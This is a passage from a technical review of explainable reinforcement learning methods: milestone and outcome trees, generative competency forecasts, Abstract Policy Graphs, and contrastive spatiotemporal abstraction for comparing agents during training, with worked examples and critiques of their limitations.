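Since r₁ can't exceed 1, q must be at least 0.81, and r₂ must lie between 0.32 and 0.45. If failures were the rarer outcome, as one would hope with a trained agent, the tree missed more than half of them, and predicting success every time would have been at least 81% accurate. The headline figure of 87% is therefore a poor guide to whether the tree can warn of a dangerous starting position.

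The strategy tree has a similar problem, with a balanced accuracy of 43.62%, far below its ordinary accuracy of 78.36%. It still does well above a tree that always gives the same answer, which would have a balanced accuracy of 20% if five labels occur in the test data. Acharya and colleagues attribute the gap between the two accuracies to the unbalanced labels, which stop the tree from finding conditions for the rarer ones. They suggest collecting more data or reconsidering the milestones.

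More data may not be enough, because the method also limits the tree's depth and requires every new branch to reduce the impurity by a minimum amount. In a group where 2% of the steps have a rare label and the rest share another, the impurity is only 0.04, so even a perfect test for the rare label reduces it very little. Giving each label equal weight in training would make such branches worthwhile but would probably lower overall accuracy.

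The strategy tree predicts milestones, not actions, so neither of its figures measures fidelity. An agent heading for a pod up and to the right could move up or right first, and the label would be the same.

### Learning from imagined trajectories

Training on imagined data lowered the strategy tree's accuracy by 2.8 percentage points and its balanced accuracy by 5.9 points. For the outcome tree, the drops were 1.0 and 2.8 points. These are small losses for a method that needs no further runs of the real agent, and Acharya and colleagues hope to use it to find the conditions for success before an agent enters a new setting. The larger drop in balanced accuracy suggests that accuracy falls most on rare behaviour, although the paper doesn't report repeated runs that would show how much these figures vary by chance.

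The conditions also appear in a different order in the trees from real data than in those from imagined data. Acharya and colleagues see this as a possible way to find where the world model differs from the environment.

A more serious risk arises because the agent plans with the same model that generates the imagined data. If the model underestimates how fast the adversary closes in, the planner will take routes that are too risky, and those routes will look safe in the imagined trajectories. The summary would then repeat the agent's mistake. Checking against at least some real episodes, as in this experiment, is the obvious safeguard.

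### What "strategy" means here

Acharya and colleagues say they use the word "strategy" loosely, because a milestone may have nothing to do with the reward the agent is optimising. For example, "caught" is a label even though the agent loses reward when the adversary catches it. The label records what happened next, which can differ from what the agent was pursuing. If an agent swerves away from the adversary and happens to cross a fuel pod, the whole swerve gets a fuel label. If it heads for pod A, finds the way blocked and turns to pod B, the steps towards A get the label for B.

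In this experiment, one could check the label directly by comparing it with the milestone in the whole sequence of actions that the planner selects at every step. A policy that is a single neural network has no such plan to inspect, and a later family of policy graphs attributes intentions by probability instead.

The labels also omit how the agent gets to a milestone. Charles River Analytics' *Scientists Teach Artificial Intelligence Agents to Know Their Own Strengths* describes an agent that learned to keep well clear of obstacles on slippery floors and to take the shortest path on normal ones. If both routes lead to the same goal, they get the same next-milestone label. The company's researchers grouped the recorded paths by similarity and recovered the different strategies without milestones. *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (2022) uses "strategy"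 in another sense, for a group of similar activation patterns inside a neural network.

The simple definition is good enough for forecasting, because a person who wants to stay out of a robot's way needs to know where it will go next, not why. The definition is less suitable for explaining a choice or predicting what the agent would do if pod B were missing.

### From conditions to probabilities

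In later work, Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2022) kept the imagined trajectories but dropped the decision trees. *Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models* describes how they estimated an agent's chance of success from a given starting state. Their new world model is a variational autoencoder, a neural network that generates varied samples resembling its training data, with an added memory for earlier time steps. The program generates many complete trajectories and counts how many meet the user's criterion. For a simulated robot arm that pushes a ball, this produced statements such as "83% confidence in ball reaching target within 15 seconds".

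An accurate probability is more informative than the outcome tree's yes or no. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one that always predicts 50% scores 0.25. Over 1,000 starting conditions, the new model averaged 0.088 on the robot arm and 0.145 on CartPole, better than two simpler networks on both tasks.

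The same kind of model did worse on a harder version of the arm task. *Learning to Forecast Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainties over Long Horizon Trajectories* (Acharya, Russell and Ahmed, 2023) used it as a baseline, and it scored 0.391, worse than always predicting 50%. The paper's improved version separates randomness in the environment, which no amount of data can remove, from uncertainty due to limited data, which more data can reduce. It scored 0.072 on the arm task. On a simulated drone with an unknown payload, it scored 0.190, and 0.245 when training data was scarce. The latter is hardly better than a constant guess.

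The distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty matters to anyone reading a forecast. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Competency Assessment of Autonomous Agents* (2022), the forecast chance of success was 75.2% in a noisy environment that the model had trained on and 84.3% in starting states outside its training range. The model's epistemic uncertainty was also higher in those starting states, at 0.690 bits compared with 0.508, so a supervisor who saw only the percentages could easily trust the agent more there.

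A forecast can also go out of date during a task. In *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (2023), Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir had a simulated delivery robot make a new forecast whenever its observations were very unlikely under the old one. When obstacles moved partway through, it completed significantly more deliveries than a robot that made one forecast at the start. In *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system* (2025), Conlon, Acharya and colleagues applied a similar assessment to a simulated drone. The system reported very good confidence that it could visit at least three targets in calm air, and an even chance in wind. Simulating the 25 trial flights took about 47 seconds for a one-minute mission, which is too slow for updates in the air. The researchers had not yet tested the reports with human supervisors of aircraft.

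These forecasts don't include readable conditions like those in the 2020 trees. A supervisor who learns that the chance of success is 83% would have to ask for more forecasts to find out which change in the situation would lower it. *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also searched for conditions, in the strategy game StarCraft II, with 529 features. It used boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small trees. They can capture more complicated patterns, but people can't read them from top to bottom, so the analysis reports how much each feature contributed to a prediction.

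Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, combined imagined trajectories with conditions in a different way. They added a second model that takes an action the user expected and works backwards to how the situation would have had to differ for the agent to choose it. Users who saw these explanations understood the agent's policy significantly better.

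## Abstract Policy Graphs: Topin and Veloso, 2019

Somebody has to write predicates for Hayes and Shah's system and milestones for Acharya and colleagues'. An alternative is to group states using what the agent has learned. Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor (2016) tried this with Atari-playing agents in *Graying the black box*. They collected 120,000 game states per agent and recorded the activity in the last hidden layer of its neural network for each state. They then mapped the states with t-SNE, a technique for drawing complicated data in two or three dimensions, which placed states with similar activity close together.

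The maps showed how the agents played. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall, the agent first dug a tunnel through the left side of the wall and then kept the ball above the bricks. Once it entered the tunnel-digging clusters, it stayed in them until the tunnel was finished. But people had to find the clusters and work out what they meant by colouring the map with hand-made features, such as the ball's position, and looking at screenshots. A reviewer for ICML, the machine learning conference that published the paper, objected that "it remains largely a manual process". Milani and colleagues also point out that the method doesn't directly construct a graph.

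Topin and Veloso's algorithm, APG Gen, automates both grouping states and building the graph. It takes a trained policy, its value function and a set of recorded transitions, and produces an Abstract Policy Graph (APG). Each node is a group of states in which the agent takes the same action, and each edge gives the probability of moving from one group to another. Saulières lists five methods that compute abstract states to build such a graph, three of which rely on predefined predicates. APG Gen also needs a list of features, but it determines which of them matter in each group.

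### Splitting by action, then by value

APG Gen treats a state as a list of binary features. The transitions can come from training, when the agent was still exploring, so APG Gen first discards any in which the trained policy would have acted differently. It then groups the remaining transitions by action.

Next, it calculates the importance of every feature in every group:

I = (q₀ − q₁) × √(p₀p₁)

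Here p₀ is the share of states in the group where the feature is 0, and q₀ is the average value of those states according to the agent's value function. The terms p₁ and q₁ are the same quantities for states where the feature is 1. The program finds the largest absolute importance in any group and splits that group in two by the corresponding feature. It then recalculates the importances for the two new groups and repeats until no absolute importance exceeds a threshold, ε.

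The last step is to count transitions between groups, as in the courier's graph. Transitions that finish the task lead to a special end node.

Ideally, a group would contain only states from which the agent acts in the same way now and at every later step. Testing this directly would require predicting all future states, which often takes a lot of computation. Topin and Veloso instead use the value function, which already includes an expectation about the future and is produced by most reinforcement learning algorithms. They reason that states with similar values lead to similar rewards, so the agent probably treats them alike.

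### What the importance measure leaves out

The formula comes from *The Feature Importance Ranking Measure* (Zien, Krämer and colleagues, 2009), which presents a way to find out which features matter to any program that outputs a score. The measure averages the score for each value of a feature, then takes the standard deviation of those averages. A binary feature has only two averages, so the calculation reduces to the formula above.

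Topin and Veloso interpret the importance as the expected change in value when the feature switches from 0 to 1. However, the importance is at most half the difference between the two averages, q₁ − q₀, because that difference is multiplied by √(p₀p₁), which is never more than ½. For rarer conditions the multiplier is smaller. If a feature is 1 in only 1% of a group's states, the importance is about a tenth of the difference. With a threshold of 1, a feature that divides a group evenly has to change the average value by more than 2 to cause a split, while the rare feature has to change it by more than 10. Rare situations are therefore the most likely to be left inside a larger group.

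The formula also considers one feature at a time, so it can miss combinations. Suppose a group contains four states, one for each setting of two switches, and the value is −1 if the switches match and −9 if they don't. For each switch, the average value is −5 whether that switch is on or off, so both importances are zero and the four states stay together. Topin and Veloso argue that if no feature is important in a group, the agent treats all the group's states the same, but that inference fails in this example.

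### The cost of building a graph

APG Gen's running time grows in proportion to |F|² × n in the worst case, where |F| is the number of features and n is the number of transitions. This is much slower growth than the exponential growth of Quine-McCluskey. To calculate the importances in a group, the program passes through the group's transitions once and updates a count and a sum for each feature, so the work per transition is proportional to |F|. After a split, the chosen feature has the same value throughout each half and can't cause another split there, so each transition goes through at most |F| splits.

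The number of transitions, n, can grow quickly as features are added. In most of their experiments, Topin and Veloso gave the program transitions from half of all the states in which the task was unfinished. That is 8,192 transitions and about 1.8 million units of work with 15 features, and 268 million transitions and about 240 billion units with 30. The algorithm doesn't require half of the states, but if a good graph needed any fixed share of them, the running time would still grow exponentially with the number of features.

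### A workshop with four items

Topin and Veloso tested the algorithm on PrereqWorld, a simplified production task of their own design. The agent has to make item 1. It can have at most one of each item. Making an item may require other items and usually uses them up. Nothing changes if the agent tries to make an item it already has or one whose prerequisites are missing. Every action gives a reward of −1, except the one that finishes the task, which gives 0. The discount factor is 1.

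The paper's smallest example has four items. Item 4 needs nothing, item 3 needs item 4, and items 1 and 2 both need items 3 and 4. Making an item always uses up its prerequisites, so the world is deterministic. For an agent that starts with nothing, the best sequence is to make items 4, 3, 4 and 1. The agent has to make item 4 twice because making item 3 uses up the first one.

Item 2 does not help the agent reach the goal, so having it affects neither the best action nor the value. The eight unfinished states therefore form four pairs.

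| Items the agent has, with or without item 2 | Best action | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Neither 3 nor 4 | make 4 | −3 |
| Only 4 | make 3 | −2 |
| Only 3 | make 4 | −1 |
| 3 and 4 | make 1 | 0 |

APG Gen first sorts the states by action. The group "make 4" contains four states, with values −3, −1, −3 and −1. Two of them include item 3 and two do not, so the importance of item 3 is

(−3 − (−1)) × √(½ × ½) = −1

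The average value is −2 both with and without item 2, so that item has zero importance. Items 1 and 4 are missing from all four states and also have zero importance. In the other two groups, all states have the same value, so no item can split them.

Topin and Veloso recommend setting the threshold to the smallest difference in value between the best action and the second-best. In PrereqWorld this difference is 1, the value lost by wasting an action. Their pseudocode splits a group only if an importance is greater than the threshold. The importance of item 3 has a magnitude of exactly 1, so the four states stay together.

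The resulting graph has three nodes and an end node. Two of the four transitions from "make 4" lead to "make 3" and the other two lead to "make 1", so each of these edges gets a probability of 50%. "Make 3" always leads back to "make 4", and "make 1" always leads to the end. The policy and the world are both deterministic, so the 50% edges appear only because the "make 4" node combines two different stages of the job.

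Following the graph from an empty workshop gives these predictions.

| Actions already taken | What the agent does next | What the graph predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | make 4 | make 4 |
| 1 | make 3 | 50% make 3, 50% make 1 |
| 2 | make 4 | 50% make 4, 50% finished |
| 3 | make 1 | 25% make 3, 25% make 1, 50% finished |
| 4 | finished | 25% make 4, 75% finished |

The graph's average of four actions is correct for this starting point, although most of the individual predictions are wrong. When the agent is about to make item 3, it needs three more actions, including that one, but the graph's average is five because it includes repeated trips around the loop.

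With a threshold of 0.9, the program splits "make 4" by item 3, which adds only one node. All the importances are then zero, and the graph becomes the true chain: make 4 without item 3, make 3, make 4 with item 3, make 1, end. Every edge has a probability of 100%.

Splitting at a tie would also fix this exact case, but not close variants of it. Suppose each prerequisite has a 20% chance of surviving when the agent uses it. An agent with neither item 3 nor item 4 then has a value of −2.8, which lowers the importance of item 3 to 0.9. The importance also depends on how often each state appears in the data. If the agent starts once in each of the eight states of the deterministic world and runs to the end every time, it makes item 4 three times as often when it has item 3 as when it doesn't. The importance falls to 0.87, and the probabilities on the edges from "make 4" change to 25% and 75%.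 Comparing q₁ − q₀ itself with the threshold would split the group in all these cases, but it would also cause more splits based on few observations.

### Paths that the agent never takes

Policy graphs can contain paths that the agent never follows, even though every transition in them really happened. The loop in the four-item graph is an example of this problem. The agent arrives at "make 4" either at the start of the job or after making item 3, and it leaves to make either item 3 or item 1. The agent uses only two of the four combinations, but the graph allows all four because it doesn't record how the agent arrived.

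This makes it harder to check a policy for loops, because a loop in the graph is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove a fault. A supervisor looking at the four-item graph would conclude that the agent might make items 3 and 4 over and over, but running the agent from each state in the loop would show that it doesn't. If the recorded transitions include a real loop, the graph will include one too, because each of the agent's steps corresponds to an edge.

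### Describing the nodes

The splits also describe each node. Topin and Veloso record the features the program used to create each group and the values of those features in the group. These values and the action determine whether a state belongs to the group. In the four-item world with the lower threshold, the two halves of "make 4" become "makes item 4 without item 3" and "makes item 4 with item 3".

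The same record also explains single decisions. For any state, the features used in the splits are the relevant ones, and Topin and Veloso say that the agent is "oblivious to changes in the other features". This isn't quite right, because the first division is by action and uses no features. For example, the record for the group "make 3" is empty because the program never splits it, even though an agent that has only item 4 will make item 4 instead of item 3 if somebody takes it away. The record explains differences between states with the same action, not why the agent chose that action.

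Listing the features that have the same value throughout a group would fill some of this gap. For "make 3", this gives "has item 4 and lacks item 3", which is exactly the right condition. Topin and Veloso's example seems to include such features. In a world with eight items, they describe one node as the states in which the agent has items 2 and 3 and makes item 1. Items 2 and 3 are the two prerequisites of item 1, so a person who knows the production rules can confirm that the agent follows those rules. The program could not have split a "make 1" group on these items, since every state in that group has both.

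### Which features matter

For their main experiments, Topin and Veloso generated random versions of PrereqWorld. Each result combines 100 worlds, and for the tests of features and actions they evaluated each world 1,000 times. They computed the policies and value functions by value iteration, which repeatedly applies the Bellman equation to every state.

One experiment tested whether a graph built from some of the states can identify the important features in others. In worlds with 15 items, Topin and Veloso checked whether the graph correctly classified each feature as important or unimportant. Over 93% of classifications were correct when the graph was built from 10% of the unfinished states. Using 80% of them raised accuracy to 98.7% in both deterministic and stochastic worlds.

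These are good results, but the paper doesn't report what share of the features are important. If only three of the 15 features mattered in a typical state, calling every feature unimportant would be correct 80% of the time. The improvement with more data is easier to interpret, since the error rate falls from almost 7% to 1.3%.

Topin and Veloso think that the remaining errors come from the greedy order of the splits, because the program always chooses the split with the largest importance at the time. Missing states can also cause errors. In the four-item world, suppose the data for "make 4" includes only the state with no items and the state with items 2 and 3. Item 2 then predicts the value just as well as item 3, and with a threshold below 1 the program might split on item 2. A new state with item 3 alone would go in the wrong half, and the graph would predict that the agent makes item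 4 and then item 3, when it actually makes item 4 and then item 1.

The importance measure can't prevent this kind of mistake. Zien and colleagues designed it to account for correlations, so a feature can be rated important even if the scoring program never uses it. They present this as an advantage because it helps reveal patterns in the data. In a description of an agent, however, it can lead a reader to attribute the agent's behavior to something the agent ignores, much as the fire and the obstacle appeared in the answer about rescuing a victim.

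### Predicting several actions ahead

Topin and Veloso tested the Markov assumption in a second experiment. They used the graphs to predict the distribution of the agent's actions several steps ahead, then compared these predictions with the true distribution. The table for the four-item world shows such predictions.

In stochastic worlds with 15 items, predictions became steadily less accurate the further ahead they went, with no sudden drop. Topin and Veloso conclude that the Markov assumption is reasonable. They attribute the decline to averaging transition probabilities within each group, the same problem that made the courier's graph wrong about when the courier would reach the door's column. Later researchers have tried to reduce such errors by training agents so that their graphs are more accurate.

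Topin and Veloso report that the predictions were consistently correct in deterministic worlds, and they show a graph for one with eight items in which every edge has a probability of 1. The four-item world is a counterexample at the threshold they used, so determinism does not guarantee perfect prediction. The results may differ because they kept only random worlds in which the expected number of actions was within 10% of twice the number of items. That would be about eight actions for four items, but the small example never needs more than four. The example therefore shows a weakness of the algorithm but not how often it occurs in larger worlds.

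The averages also don't show which predictions fail. The four-item graph gives a 50% chance of finishing after two actions, although finishing that quickly is impossible from an empty workshop. A few errors like this would hardly change an average over many states and worlds.

### The size of the graph

The third experiment measured how large the graphs become. Topin and Veloso varied the number of items from 5 to 30, which increased the number of states from 32 to 1,073,741,824. The number of nodes grew more slowly than the number of items, so even the largest graphs had far fewer nodes than the task had states. They suggest that a graph's size depends more on how many actions the task takes than on how many states it has.

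That explanation fits the way they generated the worlds. A world with 30 items has about a billion states but takes only around 60 actions to solve, and many states differ only in items that don't matter at that stage, so a method that ignores irrelevant features should do well. Many real tasks have this structure, but an agent that responds to fine differences between states would need more groups. The graph can still become large despite the limit on running time, because repeated splitting can in principle separate every combination of features.

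A small graph isn't necessarily easy to understand. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that Topin and Veloso evaluated the graph's interpretability computationally, based on how the size of the explanation grew. In the four-item example, the smaller of the two graphs is the misleading one, so size alone is a poor measure of interpretability.

### Equal values and different behaviour

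APG Gen's central assumption is that the agent treats states alike if it takes the same action in them and their values are similar. The courier robot violates this assumption. With the parcel on board, cells (3,1) and (2,2) both have a value of −6, and the robot goes right in both. After a successful move from (3,1), it goes up towards the door, but after one from (2,2), it goes right again. In a group with only these two states, every feature would have zero importance, so APG Gen would never separate them.

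Zahavy and colleagues had already found something similar in a trained neural network. In the game Seaquest, a submarine has to surface for air but loses a life if it surfaces without a rescued diver. When its oxygen ran low, the agent surfaced if it had a diver, and otherwise stayed just below the surface and kept shooting. Having a diver clearly affected what the agent did later but did not raise its value estimates. When the submarine has plenty of oxygen and is shooting at enemies, APG Gen could therefore group states with and without a diver together, and the graph would not show clearly what happens when the oxygen runs low.

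APG Gen can also make the opposite error. If the courier received a bonus for some parcels but carried all of them along the same route, the bonus would change the values without changing any action, and APG Gen could split the groups by type of parcel. The extra nodes would correctly show differences in expected reward, but would make the graph larger without helping anyone predict the agent's movements.

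Topin and Veloso say that other measures could replace the value function. Comparing the agent's next few actions would be closer to what they want from a group, and would take little computation in a deterministic simulator. In a stochastic world, it would require simulating many futures for each state, which the value function avoids.

### From PrereqWorld to other agents

PrereqWorld suits the algorithm unusually well because its features are already binary and each one means something to a person. For other tasks, somebody has to convert the state into binary features first, which has the same drawbacks as writing predicates. The agent can still use the original state, but the algorithm can split only on the converted features.

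The policy also has to be deterministic, because the program starts by sorting states by the single action the agent takes in each. An agent that picks at random among three directions at a red light has no single action to sort by. Topin and Veloso describe how to average action probabilities over a group of states, but their algorithm and experiments cover only deterministic policies.

Topin and Veloso also tested no neural networks, although they give the difficulty of checking neural networks as the reason for their work. They used value iteration, which gave them essentially exact value functions. A network's estimates contain errors, and APG Gen cannot distinguish an error from a real difference between states. For example, Zahavy and colleagues found that their Pacman agent gave a low value to states in which a highly rewarding bonus box was visible. A graph built from such estimates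 might still help people understand the agent, but the accuracy figures from PrereqWorld are weak evidence of how well it would predict the agent's actions.

The 2019 paper also included no results from human participants. Topin and Veloso wrote that they were conducting a user study of different ways to present the explanations, and that the explanations needed restructuring for non-experts. In *CAPS*, McCalmon, Le and colleagues (2022) later showed lay people a graph made with this method, without descriptions of its nodes. Only 3% of responses identified both the agent's current node and its next action.

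## One abstraction for comparing several agents: Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2022

An Abstract Policy Graph describes one finished policy. Developers often need to compare policies, for example at two stages of training or before and after a change to the reward. If they drew a graph of each, APG Gen would group the states differently for each policy, because it splits states by the agent's own actions and values. A node in one graph might overlap three nodes in the other, which makes it hard to tell a change in behaviour from a change in grouping.

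Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2022), in *Summarising and Comparing Agent Dynamics with Contrastive Spatiotemporal Abstraction*, solve this by using one set of abstract states for all the policies. Their program chooses the abstract states that make the policies' transitions differ as much as possible, then builds one graph per policy with those states as nodes. For an agent in training, it also divides the learning history into time windows and builds one graph per window. Earlier methods of this kind handled only one fixed policy.

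### Jensen-Shannon divergence

The program needs a number for how much the policies differ, and Bewley and colleagues use the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD). It measures how much a single observation reveals, on average, about which of several distributions it came from. The formula is

JSD = H(Σ ρᵢJᵢ) − Σ ρᵢH(Jᵢ)

Here Jᵢ is the distribution of transitions under policy i, ρᵢ is the weight of that policy, and H is the entropy. The dit library's documentation, *Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, describes this as "the entropy of the mixture minus the mixture of the entropy".

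Suppose a robot patrols two rooms, A and B. Before training, it is equally likely to be in either room after each step. After training, it changes rooms at every step. The table shows each transition type's share of all transitions.

| Transition | Before training | After training | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → A | 1/4 | 0 | 1/8 |
| A → B | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| B → A | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| B → B | 1/4 | 0 | 1/8 |
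| Entropy in bits | 2 | 1 | 1.81 |

With equal weights, the divergence is 1.81 − (2 + 1)/2 = 0.31 bits. An observer who sees the robot stay in a room knows that it is untrained, but if the robot changes rooms, there is only a two-in-three chance that it is trained. The divergence would be zero for identical policies and one bit for policies with no transitions in common.

The robot spends half its time in each room both before and after training, so comparing visits alone would show no difference. Putting both rooms in one group would also hide the change, because every transition would then lead from that group to itself.

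### Splitting states, then time

The input is a list of transitions, each with a state, the next state and a number identifying the policy that produced the transition. The method uses no actions, rewards or value function, so it works with any learning algorithm. However, the edges of the graphs show where the agent went but not which action it took. If a floor became slippery during training, the resulting change in transitions would also look like a change in the agent.

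The program starts with one group that contains all states. It tries splitting every group in two at every candidate threshold of every feature, and for each split it recounts the transitions and calculates the new divergence. It keeps the split with the largest gain and repeats the search. Each final group is a box with simple limits, such as a height between 3 and 7, and the splits form a tree that a person can read.

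The program then keeps these groups and divides time in the same way. It pools all episodes into one window, tries every cut between two episodes, and keeps the one that makes the transitions in the resulting windows most different. Together, the two stages try to maximise

JSD − α(m − 1) − β(n − 1)

where m is the number of abstract states and n is the number of windows. Without the two penalties, the program could keep cutting until every state had its own group, because a cut never lowers the divergence. With them, a new group has to add more than α and a new window more than β. Bewley and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, the divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups or windows, so the gains eventually fall below the penalties. A third setting, ε, is the minimum length of a window.

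The right penalty depends on how many agents or policies are being compared. For two equally weighted agents, the divergence can't exceed one bit, so an α of 0.05 bits allows at most 20 groups. For 750 equally weighted policies, the maximum divergence is about 9.6 bits, so the same α allows far more groups.

The penalty on windows also discourages dividing short phases of training. The gain from dividing a window equals its share of the data times the divergence between its two parts. With a β of 0.01, a window that holds half the data is worth dividing only if the divergence is above 0.02, while one that holds 5% needs a divergence above 0.2.

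### An agent learning a maze

In the first experiment, an agent steered a marker through a 10 × 10 square with horizontal walls at heights 3 and 7. A goal worth +100 was on the right, with a penalty region worth −100 just below it. An episode ended when the marker entered either region or after 200 steps. The agent changed its policy only between episodes, so 750 episodes of learning gave 750 policies to compare.

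The program made 11 cuts, which produced 12 abstract states. The data contained the marker's coordinates but nothing about the walls, yet the first cut was at height 3 and the third at height 7. One abstract state covers a junction at the upper wall where the agent had to learn to turn sharply right. Another covers part of the top edge, along which the agent slid to the goal late in training.

The first cut in time came at episode 397, and further cuts gave 10 windows. Many of their boundaries coincide with jumps or turns in the learning curve, which plots reward per episode. This suggests that the windows are sensible. A developer could have found those moments from the curve alone, but the graphs add information about what changed.

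Bewley and colleagues compare the transition graphs for windows 3 and 10, drawing more frequent nodes and edges darker. The window 10 graph has fewer prominent edges, and more of the movement leads towards the goal. No edge leads into the group in the bottom-left corner, so the agent is there only if an episode starts there, and it always leaves for the same neighbouring group.

Bar charts show the agent's visits to each group in all ten windows. At first it visits the groups about equally often, then it spends more and more time in one group beyond the upper wall. Visits to the bottom-left corner rise temporarily twice, in periods when the agent kept failing to get out. Another chart shows where it goes from the junction at the upper wall. In window 6 it often gets stuck below the wall, but later it usually turns past it. The learning curve could show that reward fell in such a period, but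 not where the agent was stuck.

The graphs are still a lot to read. With 12 groups and an extra node for the end of an episode, each graph can have up to 156 edges, or 1,560 over ten windows. Many of these edges are empty or rare, but a reader would probably need the bar charts to decide which graphs to look at.

### An agent learning to land

The second experiment used LunarLander, a standard task in which a craft with two engines must land gently between two flags. Its state has eight features, including position, speed and tilt. To test the time windows, Bewley and colleagues ran a random policy for 250 episodes, then switched learning on for another 250. The behaviour doesn't change in the first half, so a good method should make no cuts there.

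| | Maze | LunarLander |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 750 | 500 |
| Features of the state | 2 | 8 |
| Abstract states | 12 | 12 |
| Time windows | 10 | 6 |
| Shortest window allowed | 25 episodes | 15 episodes |

The program passed this test, placing all five cuts in time after learning began and before the reward settled at about 150. The graphs show that the craft drifted away from the centre early on, then stopped approaching from the left for a while, and finally landed, tending to approach along a curve. To explain these changes, Bewley and colleagues needed a key with a verbal label for each group, because a box in eight dimensions is hard for a reader to interpret. CAPS, by contrast, generates descriptions for its clusters.

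They also pick a prototype episode for each window, the one whose transitions are most typical of that window, so a developer can watch six recordings instead of 500.

The same probabilities can be used to find which window of the agent's history a single episode fits. In one successful landing, the craft's movements up to step 164 fitted window 2 best. It then touched down from a group where the window 2 agent had never touched down, so only the final window was still possible. If it had kept hovering, the episode would have fitted window 2 and ruled out the final window. The comparison identifies the step at which the trained agent behaved differently from the earlier version.

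However, this analysis treats a transition as impossible if it is missing from a window's data. In a short window, a rare transition may be missing by chance, and one missing transition is enough to rule out the correct window. Adding a small amount to every count would avoid this.

Both experiments follow one agent through training. The method can also compare separately trained agents, but the paper includes no such experiment.

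### Differences that come from chance

Bewley and colleagues take the cuts at the maze walls as a sign that the agent's changing ability to pass the walls caused much of the divergence. This is plausible, but chance could also have produced these cuts. In both experiments, the program chose the abstract states by comparing single episodes, and the maze agent didn't always start in the same place.

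Suppose an agent never learns, never gets past a wall, and starts half its episodes below the wall and half above. Each episode stays on one side, so a cut at the wall raises the divergence from zero to one bit even though the policy never changes. Grouping the episodes into short windows before choosing the states, which the algorithm allows, would average out most of this effect. Running the program on 750 episodes of one unchanged policy would show how large the effect is. The test with the random lander doesn't show this because it checked the cuts in time, where each window pools many episodes.

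Even with unlimited data, two identical policies can look different if their agents start in different places, just as the courier's graph changed with its starting cell.

### Behaviour that all the agents share

An abstraction built to show differences between agents can hide what they have in common. Suppose three trained couriers all get stuck stepping left and right at the door, and do so equally often. Separating the door from the cells around it then adds nothing to the divergence, so the graphs might show small differences in the couriers' routes but not the fault that makes all three useless.

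The lander shows a milder version of this. Eight of the eleven cuts concern horizontal position or speed, which Bewley and colleagues attribute to gravity largely determining the vertical motion at every stage of training. Height is important for landing, but it changed little between stages and so received few cuts. They suggest starting the abstraction with regions of interest, such as goals and penalties, which would guarantee the door its own node.

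The method can also devote groups to differences that don't matter. If one car overtakes on the left and another on the right, their transitions differ although both end up in the same place. Amitai and Amir (2021) address this in *I Don't Think So*, which compares agents by video. Their method runs one agent and checks at each step what the other would do. When they disagree, it lets the second agent continue alone for a few steps, then ranks the disagreement by how much the values of the two final states differ. This ranking puts harmless detours near the bottom, but it depends on the agents' own value estimates, which can be wrong. Bewley and colleagues mention adding actions and rewards to their states as a possible extension.

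### Differences that depend on two features

Like APG Gen, the program can miss combinations of features because it judges each cut by its immediate gain. Suppose two delivery robots work in a town with four districts. One serves the north-west and south-east, and the other serves the north-east and south-west. Both robots divide their time equally between their two districts, stay in one district during each run, and move around within a district in the same way.

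A cut between west and east puts half of each robot's transitions on each side, so it doesn't increase the divergence. Neither does a cut between north and south. The program therefore stops with the whole town in one group and finds no difference between the robots. Making both cuts would give a divergence of one bit, the maximum for two robots, because they never work in the same district.

Computer scientists call this an XOR pattern, and it is a known problem for decision trees that make one cut at a time. *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (2024) proves this for trees that predict a number. If two of 101 features form an XOR pattern, the paper's bound implies that such a tree, even when trained on eight million examples, has at least half the expected squared error of a constant guess. The proof doesn't cover divergences between transition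 distributions, but the difficulty is the same.

Looking ahead two cuts would solve the example of the four districts. *A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees* (2026) illustrates this for classification with XOR data. But the extra search takes a lot of computation. With candidate thresholds 0.1 apart, the maze has about 200 possible first cuts but tens of thousands of pairs of cuts.

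Perfectly balanced patterns like the one in the town are probably rare. If one robot spent a little more time in the west, the first cut would give some gain, although it might still be less than α. Bewley and colleagues tested their method of choosing cuts on four sets of simulated random walks, and it always gave a higher divergence than random cuts. A program that picks each cut to maximise the divergence is expected to do better than random cuts, and the test doesn't show how far the result is from the best possible abstraction.

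### Work since 2022

Bewley's doctoral thesis, *Tree Models for Interpretable Agents* (2024), includes the contrastive method among several uses of trees to explain agents. It lists more scalable and closer-to-optimal ways of learning trees as future work.

Other researchers have also compared stages of training. *AutoDOViz* (2023) shows transition graphs from early and late training with ten groups of states. It forms the groups by clustering, so they are not chosen to show where behaviour changed. *Policy Optimization with Sparse Global Contrastive Explanations* (2022) describes the regions where a new policy acts differently from the current one. It also gives the expected outcomes of both policies, which the divergence does not measure.

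More recent methods analyze individual actions. *STACHE* (2025) finds the states around a given state in which the agent would choose the same action. In a simulated taxi task, these regions grew during training for driving and shrank for picking up and dropping off passengers, actions that are right in only a few places. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) scores how well logical rules capture each action as training proceeds. In one task, the score for loading rose considerably while the scores for movement hardly changed. Graphs without actions on their edges can't directly show these differences between actions.

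### Whether comparisons help people

Bewley and colleagues ran no user study, and Bewley's thesis still lists thorough user evaluations as future work. They justify the method partly with theories from philosophy and psychology that people explain events by contrasting them with an alternative. Studies of related methods suggest that contrastive explanations help with some tasks but not others.

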